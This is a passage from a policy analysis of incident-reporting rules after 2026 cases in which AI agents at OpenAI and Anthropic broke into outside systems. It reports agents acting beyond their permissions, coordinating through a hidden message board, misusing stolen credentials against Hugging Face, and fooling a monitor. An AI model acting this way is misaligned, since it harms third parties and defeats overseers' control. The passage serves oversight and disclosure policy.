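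In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the request the first test of the office's powers. The office had already found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the Commission's questions among the main developments. The Commission doesn't have to publish the companies' answers.

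### The clocks applied to the Hugging Face attack

If every rule had been in force and had covered the attack, the reporting deadlines would still have depended on which of three dates OpenAI counted from. On about 26 May, staff saw that agents were online when they should not have been and were leaving one another messages. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over the Artifactory server. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files.

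| Deadline | From 26 May | From 5 July | From 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, CIRCIA) | 29 May | 8 July | 23 July |
| Four business days (SEC) | 1 June | 9 July | 24 July |
| Five days (EU code) | 31 May | 10 July | 25 July |
| 15 days (California) | 10 June | 20 July | 4 August |

Counting from 20 July, none of the deadlines would have mattered. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day.

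Counting from 5 July, the five-day limit would have ended on 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face's systems. California's 15-day limit would have ended on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out on its own.

All the deadlines counted from 26 May would have passed at least a month before the attack. But a report then could not have named a victim, unless OpenAI already knew that agents were misusing Hugging Face users' login tokens. California's emergency office would have had to review the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test. The report would probably have helped most inside OpenAI, where somebody senior would have had to approve a legal notice about the message board. The board's importance might then have become clear before cyber tests resumed in July.

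The starting date therefore matters more than the number of days allowed. Switching from California's limit to New York's brings the deadline forward by 12 days, while starting on 26 May instead of 20 July brings it forward by 55. Yet the laws as written point to the latest date. SB 53's deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident that already qualifies, and the code's runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved in one. In May and early July, OpenAI had evidence of a serious problem but not of the harm that the rules describe. The starting point for OpenAI's voluntary deadlines is similarly uncertain.

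Sidhu and colleagues observe that other high-risk fields collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Such a system could catch cases like the message board of late May. The reports could be confidential and only a page long, since their purpose would be to get somebody outside the team to look into the incident.

### What an incident report should contain

SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI could have met all four requirements with two sentences about the Hugging Face attack. Such a report would be enough to start a conversation with a regulator, but it would not give defenders enough information to act on.

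Two research papers from 2026 propose fuller reports. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing schemes collect different information and classify it differently, so they offer a reporting template and monitoring guidelines. They also ask when one incident ends and another begins. The answer would affect any annual total that California or New York publishes. With anonymous, combined figures, readers won't know whether a total of three includes repeat incidents at the same company.

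In September, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a report designed for security incidents that involve agents. Drawing on 23 experts, they argue that an agent's behaviour can be understood only as a sequence, so the report should record the agent's steps, the tools it used, its permissions, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and which agents passed work or messages to one another. An ordinary report that listed the commands sent to Hugging Face's servers would omit the message board, which was the main reason so many agents joined in.

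Their paper focuses on attacks against agents, such as an outsider planting false instructions in an agent's memory. But they suggest that the same description could help when the agent is the attacker, and cite the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as examples. They also warn about practical difficulties. Computers' clocks may disagree, which may be why the two companies give different times for the agents' takeover of the Modal base. A full record may contain personal data, and an attacker could break into the reporting system to learn about unfixed weaknesses.

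The nonprofit MITRE, which runs the ATT&CK catalogue, already circulates such information through its AI Incident Sharing scheme. Launched in 2024, the scheme accepts reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems and shares anonymised versions with participating organisations. This would reach more defenders than Anthropic's private agreements did in 2025. However, Pustozerova and colleagues note that MITRE's reporting work covers AI systems in general and not the features specific to agents. Anonymity also has limits when only a few companies run thousands of agents at once, because anyone who read that 700 agents had attacked a model-sharing platform would have few companies to suspect.

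### A staged norm

The following scheme separates four kinds of information that labs have often released together or not at all. It draws on the state laws, the EU code, the research proposals and the failures in the cases, but no law or standard sets it out.

| Part | Recipient | Time limit | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | The owner of the affected system | 24 hours from a reasonable belief that an agent got in | The system, the time, the agent's route if known, and a person to call |
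| Technical data | Software makers first, then other defenders | Five days from the notice | Addresses, account names, files, methods and flaws |
| Postmortem | The public | 60 days after the incident ends, with an update every four weeks until then | A dated timeline, causes, effects, the agents' instructions, an outside check and repairs |
| Sealed record | Investigators with legal authority or agreed terms | From the first alert, for at least five years | Transcripts, prompts, server logs, records of staff decisions and a copy of the model |

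The early notice takes its starting point from New York's law and its 24-hour limit from both states' rule on imminent danger, but it goes to the victim. If a lab gets no answer within a day, it should also call the country's cyber agency. Such a call would probably have saved time in Australia.

A lab has to start the sealed record before anyone knows how serious the incident is, because ordinary repairs can destroy evidence, as OpenAI's did with the agents' earlier message board. The record should include the model so that investigators can rerun it, which METR and Redwood could not do with the research prototype. The lab could publish a hash of the record, as Anthropic does for unfixed flaws. An investigator modelled on those for air crashes would also need such a record.

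OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack would have met some of these limits. It warned Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It published its technical report on 26 August, before a 60-day limit starting on 20 July would have ended on 18 September, but the report left out the agents' instructions and the results of CrowdStrike's check. In the Medicare breach, if staff found the access on 14 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email.

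### Where the norm could fail

Patching is the easiest problem to deal with, because the victim and the software maker need different information. OpenAI could warn Hugging Face about stolen credentials and tell JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory without telling either company about the other. It could tell other defenders about the flaw once JFrog had released a fix. If a fix would take years, as with a weak cryptographic algorithm, disclosure would have to be delayed for longer. The postmortem could then identify what kind of information is missing, give the reason and set a date for reconsidering whether to release it.

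Trade secrets hardly affect the early notice or the technical data, since a list of addresses reveals nothing about how a lab trains its models, but they matter more for the postmortem. SB 53 has a useful rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. Developers may remove trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each removal as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. If this rule had applied to METR and Redwood's report, OpenAI would have had to justify keeping most of the 100-plus quotations private, but it could still have withheld them unless someone with access to the sealed record disagreed.

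Copycats are a more serious concern for postmortems than for early notices. Hugging Face's sample commands, with the secrets removed, probably helped defenders more than attackers. But models train on public text and look things up during a task. The agents in July had read the paper on ExploitGym. A detailed public account of how an agent fooled a monitor could teach later models to do the same. Labs could share those details with one another and with investigators, and publish only a general description of the weakness.

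A 24-hour limit will also produce false alarms. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other runs would raise about 141 false alarms, more than 20 for every real one. If labs passed on every alert, recipients would soon stop reading them. The 24 hours should therefore start when a person has looked at the evidence and reasonably believes that an agent entered a particular outside system. Some warnings would still be wrong, but a system owner can check a specific time and address in an hour or so, and the lab can then withdraw the warning. SB 53 and the RAISE Act similarly let a developer amend its first report.

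That solution leaves a loophole, because a lab could delay the deadline by leaving alerts unread. A second limit, on how long a serious alert can wait before a person reads it, would close most of that loophole. OpenAI has promised a similar 30-minute limit for its own staff.

### Lawsuits, silence and protection for candid reports

A lab's lawyers may reasonably worry that a detailed postmortem would help the lab's opponents in court. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents. OpenAI's August report gives dates for warnings that staff did not act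 on, which is bound to interest anyone trying to prove that the company could have foreseen the attack.

Disclosure may not have caused the lawsuit, since Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. Labs have a much stronger incentive to stay quiet when the victim has noticed nothing. A lab that finds such a case in its old records may face investigations, lawsuits and bad press if it discloses it. SB 53's reporting period starts only when a lab discovers an incident, so it never starts for cases a lab hasn't searched for and found. KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies "that decided not to mention it", and nobody outside those companies can answer.

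The penalties do little to change that calculation. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined. New York will allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is enough to matter to a large lab. But all these penalties apply only where there is a duty to report, and many of the incidents of 2026 probably fell outside the state laws.

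Keeping incident reports confidential gives labs only limited protection, because the officials most likely to sue may still see them. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws, so journalists can't get them through records requests. But California lets its emergency office share reports with other state agencies, and New York tells the office that receives them to consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the law. California's SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from using a report in court, and both states' laws leave other legal remedies in place.

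Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. CIRCIA goes further by preventing a company's report to CISA from being used as evidence in court, though plaintiffs can still seek the original logs. This seems a good model for AI incidents, because telling the government what it knew would not hurt a company in court, and a victim could still prove the case from the underlying records.

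The protection should cover only reports that are prompt and as complete as the lab's knowledge at the time allowed. A lab that hid an incident or destroyed records should lose it. The protection should not extend to the postmortem's public claims, because readers need some assurance that false claims would have consequences. SB 53 already bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would protect a lab such as Anthropic, which published quickly in July and corrected its interpretation in September.

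Some people would object that even limited protection is too generous to a company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems. If a lab's own report is the clearest evidence that managers ignored a warning, the victim may struggle to prove the same thing from millions of log entries. The sealed record partly addresses this objection because it includes staff decisions and a court could order the lab to open it. But the court would need experts to search it, which will be expensive for a small victim. A public investigator could do that work once and publish the facts.

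Employees can also report incidents that their company doesn't disclose, but SB 53 protects few of them. Its special whistleblower rules cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators narrowed this definition late in the process, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. These staff must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer who saw the agents' message board in May might have met neither condition. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, but this helps little if the conduct was legal and nobody had a duty to report it.
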